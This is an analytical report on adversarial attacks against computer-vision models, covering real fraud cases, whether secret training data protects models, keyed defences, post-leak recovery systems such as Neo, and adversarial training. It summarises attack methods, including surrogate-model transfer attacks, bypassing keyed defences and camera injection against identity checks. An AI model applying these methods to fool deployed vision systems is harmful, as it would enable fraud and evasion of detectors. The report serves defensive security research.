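| What outsiders could do | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Submit inputs and obtain the model (white-box) | 4.1% |
| Submit inputs and reach the training data | 4.7% |
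| Submit inputs under black-box conditions | 34.6% |

About 16% of participants allowed fewer than 100 queries, and about the same share set no limit, while only 12% allowed between 100 and 100,000. Most query attacks in the research literature need a number in that middle range. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume more access than attackers get.

For vision systems, the 4.1% figure is probably too low. It covers only access that practitioners knew about, so it leaves out stolen files and models that someone could extract from a phone app or other product without the company's knowledge. Some participants also skipped the relevant questions but still count in the total. On the other hand, the survey covered all kinds of AI, and many participants worked with small tables of data rather than images.

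Almost half of the participants (48.1%) said they took models from third parties and trained them further, so many of their products may be vulnerable to attacks computed on the original public models.

### Has anyone been caught doing it?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They concede that they cannot prove the claim in their title.

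The researchers also obtained data from a security company whose software uses deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the software was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks that attackers have used for decades.

This is useful evidence of what ordinary criminals do, but it could not have revealed the best attacks, because the researchers looked only at pages that the software classified with low confidence. A well-made adversarial example makes a model give the wrong answer with high confidence, so it would not have been among those pages.

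*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for that claim and concerns software that detects network intrusions. Nobody seems to have published a newer search of the incident database for attacks on vision systems.

MITRE's catalogue separates real incidents from exercises by researchers and red teams. This matters because *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), which reviews the catalogue's cases, notes that academics carried out some supposedly real-world attacks without malice. It is often unclear who would want to carry out similar attacks maliciously.

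One of these exercises is the closest match to an attack with leaked material. A red team used a valid account to enter a company's network and copied a model and its training data. The team prepared adversarial examples on its own machines, checked them against the live service and then used them successfully. MITRE's list of steps does not specify whether the model worked on images. The exercise shows that skilled people can carry out the whole sequence from theft to evasion, though this team had permission to try.

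In another exercise, a red team started with the public model that the target was based on, so it did not need to steal anything. An automated program kept altering a picture and checking the model's answers until the model got it wrong, and people could not see the change.

### Wigs, fake cameras and decoys

The real incidents with the largest known losses used simpler methods. According to MITRE, one man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021. He obtained forged driving licences that combined other people's details with photos of himself in wigs, then wore the matching wig in the selfie that ID.me, an identity-checking company, compared with each licence. He collected at least $3.4 million and later went to prison.

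The face matching arguably worked correctly, since the selfie and the licence showed the same man. The system failed because it accepted a forged licence, and a model that resisted every adversarial example would have accepted it too.

In a larger fraud in China, which began in 2018, two people got into a local government's tax system, sent invoices from a shell company and collected $77 million, according to PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes MITRE's cases. They used camera injection, which feeds prepared video to an app in place of the phone's own camera. PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* says a virtual camera app showed the face check generated video of the victim.

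MITRE (2023) calls this "an adversarial attack on a facial recognition system", so a count of adversarial attacks using that definition would include it. However, the fraudsters gave the system a convincing picture of the right face, which it was built to accept, and the published steps involve no gradients or knowledge of the model's weights.

Camera injection is still a viable method. In *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, Mitchell (2025) reports that a red team at iProov, which sells face checks, passed a mobile identity check under a false identity in a test environment. The team used widely available face-swapping tools and virtual camera software, and also defeated the test for a live person. iProov has a commercial interest in showing that such checks can fail.

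The ordinary alternatives for armies are camouflage and decoys. Zhang and colleagues point out that a method that fools both people and software is usually better than one that fools only software, because an analyst may look at the same picture. A net over a vehicle hides it from detectors of any design, and the enemy cannot undo that with a software update. Decoys produce so many false detections that analysts waste time or stop trusting the system. The RAND study did not test decoys, so it does not compare their cost with that of an adversarial patch.

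The study does compare crude and computed methods on sound. A speaker-recognition program identified the right person 82% of the time. A computed attack lowered this to 70%, adding static lowered it to 56%, and slightly reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32%. The computed attack was at a disadvantage because the researchers had aimed it at a different program, one that turns speech into text. Still, an attacker who only wants a system to fail may not need anything more sophisticated than noise.

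Computed changes have a clearer advantage when the picture must still look normal to a person, as when an attacker tries to get an image past a content filter. Even then, the attacker may first try something simple, such as mirroring the picture. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers choose the easiest method that works, and that researchers usually count queries but not human effort. AI coding tools may have made computed attacks more attractive since 2023.

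### What missing reports can show

When an attack makes a filter pass a banned picture or a detector miss a vehicle, the operator may never find out, and anyone who does will probably assume it was an ordinary error. To tell the difference, an investigator would need the original image and a reason to examine it. Fraud is easier to discover because money goes missing, so incident databases probably overrepresent it relative to attacks that only evade detection.

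Attackers also have reason to keep a working method secret. Zhang and colleagues note that a defender who discovers an adversarial pattern can easily retrain the model to recognise it, so the pattern may stop working once it is discovered.

How much we can infer from the lack of public reports therefore depends on how often such attacks become public. If one in ten did, the chance of 30 attacks all staying hidden would be only about 4%, so the lack of reports would be good evidence that there had been fewer than 30. If only one in a hundred did, the chance of even 300 attacks all staying hidden would be about 5%.

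Nobody knows how often these attacks happen, and the rate surely varies by type of attack. A sticker that made cars brake for a false sign at a busy junction would soon attract attention, so repeated attacks of that kind would probably have been reported. Someone has probably already tried altering pictures to pass a content filter, and such pictures could circulate for years without anyone noticing.

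## Is keeping the training data secret an effective defence?

Keeping training data secret makes an attack harder to prepare, but it rarely stops an attacker who can collect similar pictures. It gives almost no protection to an app whose model is stored on the phone, and it probably helps most with unusual imagery, such as pictures from a military sensor. Some researchers have tried keeping a small key secret instead of the data, with mixed results.

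### The case for secrecy

Brian Sadler, a senior scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, told Breaking Defense that an adversary with a system's training data can work out its likely blind spots. "If I know your data," Sadler said, "I can create ways to fake out your system." *Big Bad Data* (2018), the article that quotes him, adds that organisations share many datasets widely because good data is hard to get.

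In the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a committee advising the US Air Force warned that an adversary who merely sees the training and test data gains an important tool for finding ways to make a system fail in use. The committee expects the Air Force to depend on cyber defences that deny adversaries access to data and queries.

The committee also found that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with ordinary protections. Later in the chapter, it concedes that an attacker could prepare such an attack on a more accessible model and transfer it to the real one, which weakens the finding considerably. AFCEA, a US association for military communications, likewise reports that attackers can affect a model without knowing its algorithm by training a substitute.

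Sadler and the committee give no measurements to support their warnings. Zhang and colleagues at RAND found that knowing the training data added only 2 to 5 points to the damage in their experiment, but they still advise the US military to protect its training data and implementation details.

The advice and the measurement are compatible, because the experiment compared attackers who had already built their surrogates and left out what the surrogates cost. An attacker without the data has to find, label and check pictures of their own. Whether that matters depends on the expected profit:

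profit = p · V − C

An attacker's expected profit is pV − C, where p is the chance that the attack works, V is the value of success and C is the cost of preparation. Suppose success is worth $10,000. With the leaked data, the attack works 90% of the time and costs $500 to prepare, so the expected profit is $8,500. Without the data, it works 88% of the time and costs $9,000 to prepare, so the attacker expects to lose $200. In this example, secrecy makes the attack unprofitable even though it lowers the success rate by only 2 percentage points.

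The benefit of keeping the training data secret disappears if the attacker can download suitable pictures for free, and it shrinks if one surrogate model serves for many attacks. An army may value success so highly that no labelling cost would deter it, but the months it spends collecting pictures could still delay the attack.

### Why a dataset makes a poor secret

The best-known argument against relying on secrecy comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher system should remain secure even if the enemy steals it. Claude Shannon later advised designers to assume that the enemy knows the system. Modern ciphers are therefore designed so that everything except a short key can be public.

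Kerckhoffs's principle allows secrecy. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding the design of a well-built system can make its flaws harder to find. But they object to making secrecy the main protection, because the flaws remain and the owner gets a false sense of security.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, apply the principle to machine learning. They allow a defender to keep a small amount of information secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A dataset compares badly with a key:

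| | Cryptographic key | Training dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 32 bytes for a common type | thousands to millions of labelled images |
| Origin | random numbers | scenes that other people can often photograph too |
| Value of a close guess | none | often nearly as much as the original |
| Who handles it | ideally one protected chip or server | photographers, labellers, engineers and suppliers |
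| Replacing it | generate a new one in under a second | collect and label new images, then retrain |

The most important difference between training data and an encryption key is that a close guess at the data is still useful. An attacker can train a useful surrogate model on pictures that merely resemble the developer's, whereas a key that is wrong by one bit will not decrypt the message. For the same reason, replacing a leaked dataset would not restore the secrecy. New pictures of the same vehicles would look much like the old ones, so the attacker's surrogate would probably keep working.

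Making a dataset useful also takes many people. At the conference Breaking Defense covered, Deborah Frincke, then research director of the US National Security Agency, said that computer specialists must work with experts in the subject, such as people who can detect camouflaged equipment. Each contractor or analyst who labels the pictures could copy them.

### Why researchers assume that the attacker knows the defence

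Researchers normally test a defence against adaptive attacks, which assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack specifically for it. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with only ready-made attacks to be of very limited use, because those attacks were designed to beat older defences.

An attack adapted to a particular defence can succeed much more often than a standard one. AutoAttack, the standard combination of attacks, succeeded only 52% of the time against *Ensemble everything everywhere*, a defence for image classifiers, when tested on a collection of small photographs. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes an adaptive attack that succeeded more than 85% of the time without any new techniques. There are many similar cases. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that bypassed 10 methods of detecting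 adversarial examples and another that defeated 13 defences.

Testing against a well-informed attacker also helps to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but someone deliberately looking for it might find it quickly.

These tests don't show how often real attackers will be so well informed. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, notes in *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers had complete control of the data and access to the model's inner workings. The National Academies' committee wants the Air Force to separate practical attacks from academic ones.

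An operator needs to know how likely the training data is to leak and how badly the system would fail if it did. The likelihood is hard to estimate, so it is safer to plan for a leak.

### Defences that hide a key

A developer can follow Kerckhoffs's principle more closely by altering every picture with the same secret key, both in training and in deployment. Even if the attacker knows the method, a surrogate trained on ordinary pictures, or with the wrong key, should have different gradients from the developer's model.

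Zhang and colleagues tried this by shuffling the pixels of each picture. Attacks became much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model, but the classifier's accuracy fell by 20%, from 73% to either 53% (if they mean percentage points) or 58% (if they mean a fifth of the original accuracy). The loss is unsurprising because their type of network recognises objects from patterns in neighbouring pixels, which shuffling breaks up.

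*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) had earlier proposed keyed defences. It required the secret alteration to be independent of the training data, so that an attacker could not learn it from the dataset. The paper also warned that an attacker who saw the altered pictures could easily discover the key.

AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, kept most of the accuracy by dividing each picture into small blocks and shuffling the values only within each block, using the same order for every block. This preserves the broad layout of the picture, so the model can still recognise objects. Shuffling whole pictures had left one model with 65% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and another with 10% on ImageNet.

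*Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) gives the number of possible orders as n!, where n is the number of values in a block. A 2-by-2-pixel block in three colours has 12 values and about 479 million orders, few enough for a computer to try them all. A 4-by-4 block has 48 values and about 10⁶¹ orders, far too many to try.

AprilPyone and Kiya gave the attacker the model's weights and the method but not the key, so the attacker had to run PGD with a guessed key. They also tested bit flipping, which inverts the brightness of half the values in a block, with the key determining which half. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10 for attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255.

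| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | PGD success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 100% |
| Shuffling, 2 by 2 blocks | 94.5% | 9.8% |
| Shuffling, 4 by 4 blocks | 91.8% | 3.3% |
| Shuffling, 16 by 16 blocks | 76.2% | 3.4% |
| Bit flipping, 4 by 4 blocks | 93.4% | 4.6% |
| Bit flipping, 16 by 16 blocks | 92.7% | 99.0% |

The last row shows that having too many possible keys to guess does not by itself protect a model. Bit flipping with large blocks has an enormous number of possible keys, yet PGD succeeded 99% of the time with the wrong one. An attacker can succeed with a similar key, just as they can with a similar dataset.

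Shuffling in 4 by 4 blocks reduces accuracy much less, by under 4 points. But AprilPyone and Kiya assumed that an attacker never sees the model's answers to pictures processed with the correct key. Their query attacks also used the attacker's own key. A product normally applies the correct key to every picture it receives, so anyone who can use the product can see those answers.

In *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024) later tested what happens without this assumption. They compared the Square Attack, which needs only the scores that a model returns, with APGD, an improved form of PGD, on models that shuffle 16 by 16 blocks. The table gives the remaining accuracy on CIFAR-10, again with a limit of 8 steps.

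| Model | No attack | APGD with the weights | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| One key | 97.7% | 93.8% | 0.4% |
| Four models with different keys, averaged | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.5% |
| The same four, averaging a random selection | 98.2% | 98.2% | 76.5% |

With one key, the model resisted an attacker who had stolen its weights but failed completely against one who only sent it pictures. The random version works better because it averages either three or all four of the models, choosing again for each query, so the attacker can't easily tell whether a score changed because of the picture or the choice of models.

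That protection may be weaker than it looks. Four models allow only five such selections, so each picture has at most five sets of scores. An attacker could send the same picture several times and average the answers, which would take more queries but remove much of the randomness. The reported tests used the standard AutoAttack, the kind of test that overestimated the robustness of *Ensemble everything everywhere*.

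Using several keys also limits the damage if one leaks. In *Enhanced Security against Adversarial Examples* (2023), a white-box attack on a four-key model failed when the attacker knew one key or none. When the attacker knew all four, the random selection made almost no difference to that attack.

### Getting around the key with the training data

An attacker who has the weights may be able to avoid the key altogether. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, do this by training a small network h to take the place of the secret alteration. They keep the stolen classifier f fixed and adjust only the new network's weights, ψ, to lower the usual loss:

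ψ* = arg min E[ L( f(h(x; ψ)), y ) ]

Here x and y are images and labels from the training data, and E is the average over them. Once the classifier labels images correctly with h in front of it, the attacker can run PGD through both networks. This attack defeated an earlier keyed defence, apparently AprilPyone and Kiya's block shuffling.

The attack uses the training data, so keeping that data secret could give a keyed model some extra protection after someone steals its weights, though it might not be much. The new network only has to learn what kind of input the classifier expects, and it could probably learn that from similar pictures with the same labels.

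Rusu and colleagues also proposed a keyed defence, LINAC. It uses a 64-bit key to generate a tiny network's random starting values, trains the network to reproduce each picture, and gives the classifier the network's internal values instead of the pixels. The bypass attack found more adversarial examples for LINAC than other methods did, but LINAC still hindered the attack. Rusu and colleagues don't claim that LINAC makes a classifier robust.

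Newer work still assumes that the attacker knows everything except the key. In *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), the attacker doesn't know a secret string of bits, so the attack treats it as random and allows for many ways the defender might have chosen it. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) describes a defence that alters data by a fixed public rule to protect against attackers who measure a chip's power use. The attacker retrained on altered data, which raised one model's accuracy from 45.5% to 56.5%. The researchers therefore call their defence obfuscation and think a fresh secret for each calculation would be more likely to work.

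The key is easiest to protect on a server. A phone or car has to contain the key to use it, so an owner who can extract the weights may also be able to extract the key. *Sitatapatra* (2019) proposes giving different systems different keys, so that an attack made on one does not transfer to the others. Someone who captures one unit can still attack that unit by watching its inputs and outputs. Separate keys could suit expensive military equipment, but the researchers consider them impractical for products that sell for a few dollars.

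These experiments made small changes to image files, so a defence that passes them might still fail against a printed patch.

### What secrecy costs and what else it protects

Secrecy reduces the number of people who can find a system's faults. Hall and colleagues credit outside testers with much of the improvement in computer security, though they also cite a warning that openness helps only if people study the code and developers fix its faults promptly. A small company that published its training data might attract attackers but no outside testers.

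An army that keeps its systems secret has to do most of the testing itself. According to DARPA (2025), no organisation in the US Department of Defense had proper guidelines for certifying and using AI red teams, and the department lacked suitable testing grounds and adequate tools. DARPA presented these gaps to potential contractors, so the situation may have improved since.

Secrecy also makes it harder for buyers to check whether a model suits their needs. The National Academies committee gives the example of a model trained without data from freezing weather, which will not be accurate in the cold. A northern city buying traffic cameras would want to know about that gap. The seller could describe the weather, places and camera angles in the data without handing over the images, or let the city test the model on the city's own pictures. Such a description could also point an attacker to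 gaps in the data, but an attacker who buys the camera can look for them anyway.

Companies have good reasons to protect training data even if a leak would not help anyone fool the model. Medical scans and photographs of faces are private. Labelled images are expensive, and a competitor could use stolen ones to build a rival product. Access controls also make it harder to tamper with the data, for example by adding pictures that train the model to give wrong outputs when a certain mark appears in an image. These reasons don't justify relying on secrecy to stop adversarial examples.

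### Official guidance and disclosure rules

Official guidance deals mostly with theft and tampering. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in several countries, recommends encryption, digital signatures and records of where data came from. It applies to vision systems as well as other AI and is voluntary, as is the guidance by Vassilev and colleagues for the US standards institute. The National Academies' committee wants the Air Force to go further and apply "zero trust" to all its AI systems, checking every user and program each time they request access.

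The European Union's AI Act limits secrecy about training data for some systems by requiring the makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the official template, they must name large public datasets and the websites that supplied the most data, but not individual images. The rule does not cover most specialised vision systems.

| System | What the AI Act requires about training data |
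|---|---|
| General-purpose model that reads pictures | a public summary |
| Face recognition that identifies people at a distance | documentation for regulators and relevant information for the buyer, once the rules for high-risk systems apply |
| Vision system in a car | little directly, because the Act leaves cars mainly to vehicle-approval law |
| Ordinary phone app with a specialised model | no public summary |
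| Sensor used only for military purposes | nothing, because the Act does not apply |

The public summaries probably help attackers very little. They could guide someone collecting similar pictures, but attacks computed on public encoders already work well against leading commercial models, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about those models' training data.

### Apps, cars and military sensors

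Keeping the training data secret does almost nothing to protect a phone app that contains its own model against adversarial examples, because an attacker who extracts the weights doesn't need the data. If the model runs on the company's server, secrecy may make the attacker's surrogate model slightly worse, but only if the app deals with something that public pictures don't cover. Limiting queries would probably help more.

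Keeping the training data secret is also a weak defence for a car. Road signs and lane markings are public, and an attacker can photograph thousands of them or buy the car and test it. The carmaker's data might still reveal which rare signs or weather conditions the model has hardly seen, and an attacker could exploit those gaps. So it is sensible to keep the data secret, but a carmaker should expect more protection from restricting access to the weights and comparing several frames and sensors.

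The case for keeping training data secret is strongest for a military sensor, because an enemy can't download its images or send it queries. In the experiments on faked-image detectors, sharing the target's training data raised one attack's success by 19 points, and a similar gain could make an attack on a sensor worth trying. No public experiment appears to have measured the effect on a real military sensor.

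Even when the training data is secret, the enemy has a large advantage because it owns the vehicles that the sensor is trained to detect. It can make its own images of them from any angle and in any weather, using a thermal camera or radar. It lacks the defender's exact camera and choice of pictures, but using a worse camera made little difference to the attack in RAND's small experiment. An army should therefore keep its training data secret but test the sensor as if the enemy already had a copy.

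## What can an operator do once a model or dataset has leaked?

An operator can't get a leaked file back, but can make it less useful to whoever has it. If the model runs on the operator's own server, the operator can switch to a specially trained replacement and add an input filter, which in laboratory tests restored the service after about seven leaks. If customers hold the model, every replacement is exposed as soon as it ships, so the operator needs defences that work against an attacker who has the weights.

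### Why ordinary retraining isn't enough

After weights are stolen, training a new model on the same images from a different random start tends to give little protection against attacks built with the stolen copy. The new model has different weights, but it has learned the same task from the same images, so its gradients still tend to point in similar directions. Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, found that attacks transferred readily between models that differed only in their random start or in the order of their training images. A new architecture may help, but an operator usually has few good ones to choose from, and nothing guarantees that attacks will transfer less.

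Collecting new images is slow. A public collection of 10,015 skin lesion images, for example, took 20 years to assemble (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022, *Post-breach Recovery*). Replacing the training set of a content filter would mean finding and labelling more pictures of violence or child abuse. New images may not solve the problem either, because attacks can also transfer between models trained on different data.

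### Neo's hidden pictures and filter

Shan and colleagues built Neo, a system for restoring a service after its model leaks. Neo relies on the attacker never having seen the replacement model. An adversarial example computed on the leaked model fits that model extremely well. The same image may also fool the replacement, but it usually fits less well, and Neo's filter measures this difference in fit.

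To make the versions differ, the operator adds hidden pictures to the training data. An image generator produces a separate set for each label, unrelated to the real task. A classifier of animals and vehicles might learn one group of traffic signs as "cat" and another as "ship". Training then lowers the total loss on both kinds of picture:

θ* = arg min [ Σ L(θ, x, y) + λ · Σ L(θ, h, l) ]

Here x and y are the real images and their labels, h is a hidden image, l is the label assigned to it, and λ sets how much the hidden images count in the loss. Every version learns from the same real images but different hidden ones. Another term in the loss trains the model to use the same internal features for real and hidden images. Otherwise, an attacker could avoid the effect of the hidden images by targeting only the features used for real ones. On four image datasets, the versions lost less than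 1 percentage point of accuracy compared with an ordinary model.

When a version leaks, the operator deploys a new one and keeps the leaked one for comparison. For each incoming picture x, the new version chooses a label y′. The filter then calculates how much larger the loss for that label is on the new version than on each leaked version j, and takes the largest difference:

Δ(x) = maxⱼ [ L(θ_new, x, y′) − L(θⱼ, x, y′) ]

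Ordinary pictures have a Δ near zero, because both versions give the answer about the same probability. In a test on CIFAR-10, attacks made on one leaked version had a Δ of about 1.62. If the leaked version gave the wrong label a probability of almost 100%, the new version gave it only about 20%. The operator sets the threshold using ordinary pictures, for example so that the filter wrongly rejects 5% of them.

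Shan and colleagues explain the gap with two linear models whose outputs differ by a constant, D. The loss is the squared distance from the attacker's desired output. If the attack brings the leaked model's output within e of the target, and e is smaller than D, the new model's output misses by at least D − e. The difference in loss is therefore at least:

(D − e)² − e² = D(D − 2e)

With D at 1 and e at 0.1, this is 0.8. A large enough D stops the attack from transferring at all, and the filter is meant for cases where it still transfers. Real networks differ in more complicated ways, so the formula explains the design but does not guarantee that the filter will work.

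### How many leaks Neo can withstand

Shan and colleagues measure a defense's success by the number of breaches recoverable (NBR), which is how many successive versions of a model can leak before attacks built on all of them succeed against the next version more than 20% of the time. An attack succeeds only if it makes the model output the particular wrong label the attacker chose.

Neo's average NBR ranged from 7.1 to 10.9 across the four collections and three kinds of attack. For PGD, the attack that Neo handled worst, the table compares Neo with three older defences that the researchers adapted for this purpose. TRS trains models to have dissimilar gradients. The cross-trained models each learn to resist attacks made on the others, and the trapdoor models contain deliberate weaknesses that leave a recognisable trace in an attack.

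| Image collection | Neo | TRS | Cross-trained models | Trapdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Skin cancer | 7.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Faces | 7.9 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet | 7.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The paper's introduction reports that the adapted ensembles are below 1. This is true of TRS on every dataset, but of the cross-trained models only on ImageNet. Neo did far better than both.

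Nearly all of Neo's protection comes from the filter. Without it, attacks made on leaked versions fooled the next version 86.6% of the time on average, so the hidden pictures alone did little. After one leak, the filter caught at least 99.3% of attacks. After seven leaks on CIFAR-10, an attacker could compute attacks against all seven versions at once, which fit each version less closely. The Δ of these attacks fell to 0.60, and the filter caught 81% of them.

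A limit of 20% is lenient toward the defender, because an attacker who uploaded ten pictures, each with an independent 20% chance of working, would have an 89% chance of at least one success. False alarms are also a problem. At the 5% setting, a service that checks a million harmless pictures a day would wrongly reject 50,000 of them. When Shan and colleagues allowed no false alarms, Neo recovered from only about four leaks. The filter also has to run every leaked version on every picture, which after seven leaks raised the time per ImageNet picture from 13 to 91 milliseconds.

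### Attacks designed to beat Neo

Shan and colleagues also tested seven attacks adapted to Neo. Some made the adversarial example fit the leaked model less closely, such as by randomly altering the picture at every step or stopping before the model became completely sure of the wrong label. But a picture that fits the leaked model less well is also less likely to fool the new one. In one test, the attacker moved each picture away from its best fit by exactly the amount the filter looked for. Fewer than 36% of the pictures fooled the new model, and 37% of those got past the filter.

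Other attacks modified the leaked models to imitate a version the attacker had not seen. The most successful tried to remove the hidden pictures' influence and train in new ones, which lowered the NBR on CIFAR-10 from 7.1 to 5.4. No later paper seems to describe an attack that breaks Neo. This is only mildly reassuring, because independent researchers have broken many defences that passed their designers' own tests.

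Neo also depends on assumptions that favour the operator. The operator has to notice the leak, and Microsoft's exposed storage account went unnoticed for nearly three years. Neo assumes the attacker has only 10% as much data as the operator, can send few queries to the new version, and cannot easily find a similar model elsewhere. The last assumption fails for a product built on a public model, because an attacker could compute the picture on that model. The picture might then not fit any leaked version closely enough for the filter to detect it. Each server also stores all the earlier versions for comparison, so one new break-in gives an attacker the whole set.

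### Choosing better replacements

Ding and colleagues, from the same group, developed a better way to choose the replacement. They train 50 candidates with different hidden data. After each leak, they make PGD attacks on all the leaked versions and deploy the candidate that these attacks fool least often. The operator can train the candidates in advance and switch within minutes, instead of leaving a leaked model running or shutting down the service.

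On CIFAR-10, an attack made on one version fooled another in the chosen sequence 19% of the time on average, but attacks made on seven leaked versions together fooled the eighth 75.2% of the time. Adding Neo's filter reduced this to 22.5%, slightly above the 20% limit, so even the improved system would not count as recovering from a seventh leak. Neo's original versions did worse in the same comparison, so Neo's published score of 7.1 on CIFAR-10 may be slightly too high, although the two papers may select the attack pictures differently.

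Zhang and colleagues at RAND tried a simpler plan called shelved models. The operator divides the training images into parts, trains a model on each, deploys one and holds the others in reserve until the deployed model leaks. With CIFAR-10 split into three, each model had only 10% to 12% accuracy under a black-box attack, compared with 18% for one model trained on all the images and 10% for random guessing.

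The same single model kept 8% against an attacker who had its weights. Switching to a shelved model after a theft would therefore gain 2 to 4 points, but the operator would have given up 6 to 8 points against ordinary black-box attacks from the start. RAND did not attack one shelved model with another, and the gain could be smaller in that case, because the stolen model shares the replacement's architecture and would probably make a better surrogate than an outsider's model. Zhang and colleagues recommend shelving only when theft of the weights is very likely. Neo avoids the main drawback by training every version on all the real images.

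### Models that resist an attacker who has the weights

Adversarial training doesn't require the operator to notice a leak or keep anything secret. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests adversarially trained models with AutoAttack, which includes attacks that use the model's weights. It also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model. Its main measure is robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a model still labels correctly under attack. A leak does not reduce this figure, because the testers already have the model's weights.

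*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 models with ordinary ones to measure how much accuracy robust models lose on unaltered pictures. The table gives the most robust model for each of three collections. The last column is the average loss in accuracy across all the robust models, relative to ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture.

| Collection | Largest change per value | Robust accuracy | Accuracy, no attack | Best ordinary model | Average cost, similar architecture |
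|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 steps | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4 steps | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

An operator who switched from the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model to the most robust one would see about 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures. Robustness probably explains only part of that increase, since the ordinary model may also have a better architecture or more training data. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist.

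Whether a robust model is worthwhile depends on how many pictures are attacks. Suppose every attack succeeds against the ordinary model. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the robust CIFAR-10 model does better overall only when attacks make up more than about 7% of pictures. For ImageNet, the threshold is about 16%. If one successful attack does as much harm as 100 ordinary mistakes, the CIFAR-10 threshold falls to about 0.08%. The operator of a plant identification app therefore has little reason to accept the robust model's extra mistakes on ordinary pictures, but the operator of a face check that guards bank accounts may have good reason to.

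These results do not cover printed patches. A leaked robust model also makes a better surrogate for attacking other robust models, as the experiments with adversarially trained classifiers showed.

A certified defence goes further and proves that no sufficiently small change can alter the model's answer to a particular picture:

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ no larger than ε

The proof holds against future attacks and against an attacker who has the weights. It does not show that the original answer was right, and it does not cover changes larger than ε. In 2022, Shan and colleagues judged that certified defences worked only for small ε and did not scale to large networks. RobustBench accepts models with such proofs but mostly ranks models by how well they withstand actual attacks.

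### Combining scales, frames and sensors

An operator can also run several models, so that an attacker's object has to fool all of them. For aerial images, Zhang and colleagues suggest resizing each image to several sizes and using a different model for each. A patch made for one size is unlikely to fool every model, and a person can check the scene when the models disagree. If several models cost too much, the operator can use one that recognises very small targets. The sensor can then stay so far away that a patch would have to be impractically large to work.

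This still helps after a leak. An attacker with all the weights can compute a patch against every model at once, but the patch has to work at all the sizes. Combining frames also makes the attack harder, because the patch must keep working as the camera moves.

An operator can make the system even harder to fool by combining different kinds of sensors, such as a camera and radar, because a printed patch cannot fool the radar model even if the attacker has its weights. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining the sensors' outputs.

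Suppose a camera and two other sensors each miss a target 10% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time, independently of one another. An attack then raises the camera's miss rate to 90%.

| Rule for reporting a target | Missed, no attack | Missed, camera attacked | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two sensors detect it | 2.8% | 17.2% | 0.7% |
| Any one sensor detects it | 0.1% | 0.9% | 14.3% |

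A majority vote keeps false alarms low but lets the attack on the camera do much more damage. Accepting any single detection almost cancels the attack but produces about 20 times as many false alarms. An army looking for a rare and valuable target might tolerate them if people review each detection, but a car that braked at every false alarm would be dangerous.

Real sensors also fail together more often than this example assumes. In the 2018 Uber crash, two of the three kinds of sensor failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping a continuous record of each object and matching new detections to that record even when their labels differ. They based this advice on the crash and on how the sensors work, and did not test a combined system under attack.

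### What a watermark can prove

A watermark helps an owner show that someone else's product contains a stolen model. The owner alters the model to give a chosen wrong answer when a picture contains a secret mark, such as a small square. If a suspect product gives the same wrong answer for pictures with the mark, it probably contains a copy of the model.

*THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets an app store add watermarks to models already inside Android apps. The tool extracts the model, rebuilds it in an editable form, changes some of its weights without retraining and puts it back in the app. This worked on 327 of 403 apps (81%). It failed on others because they blocked repackaging or decrypted their models in ways the tool could not follow.

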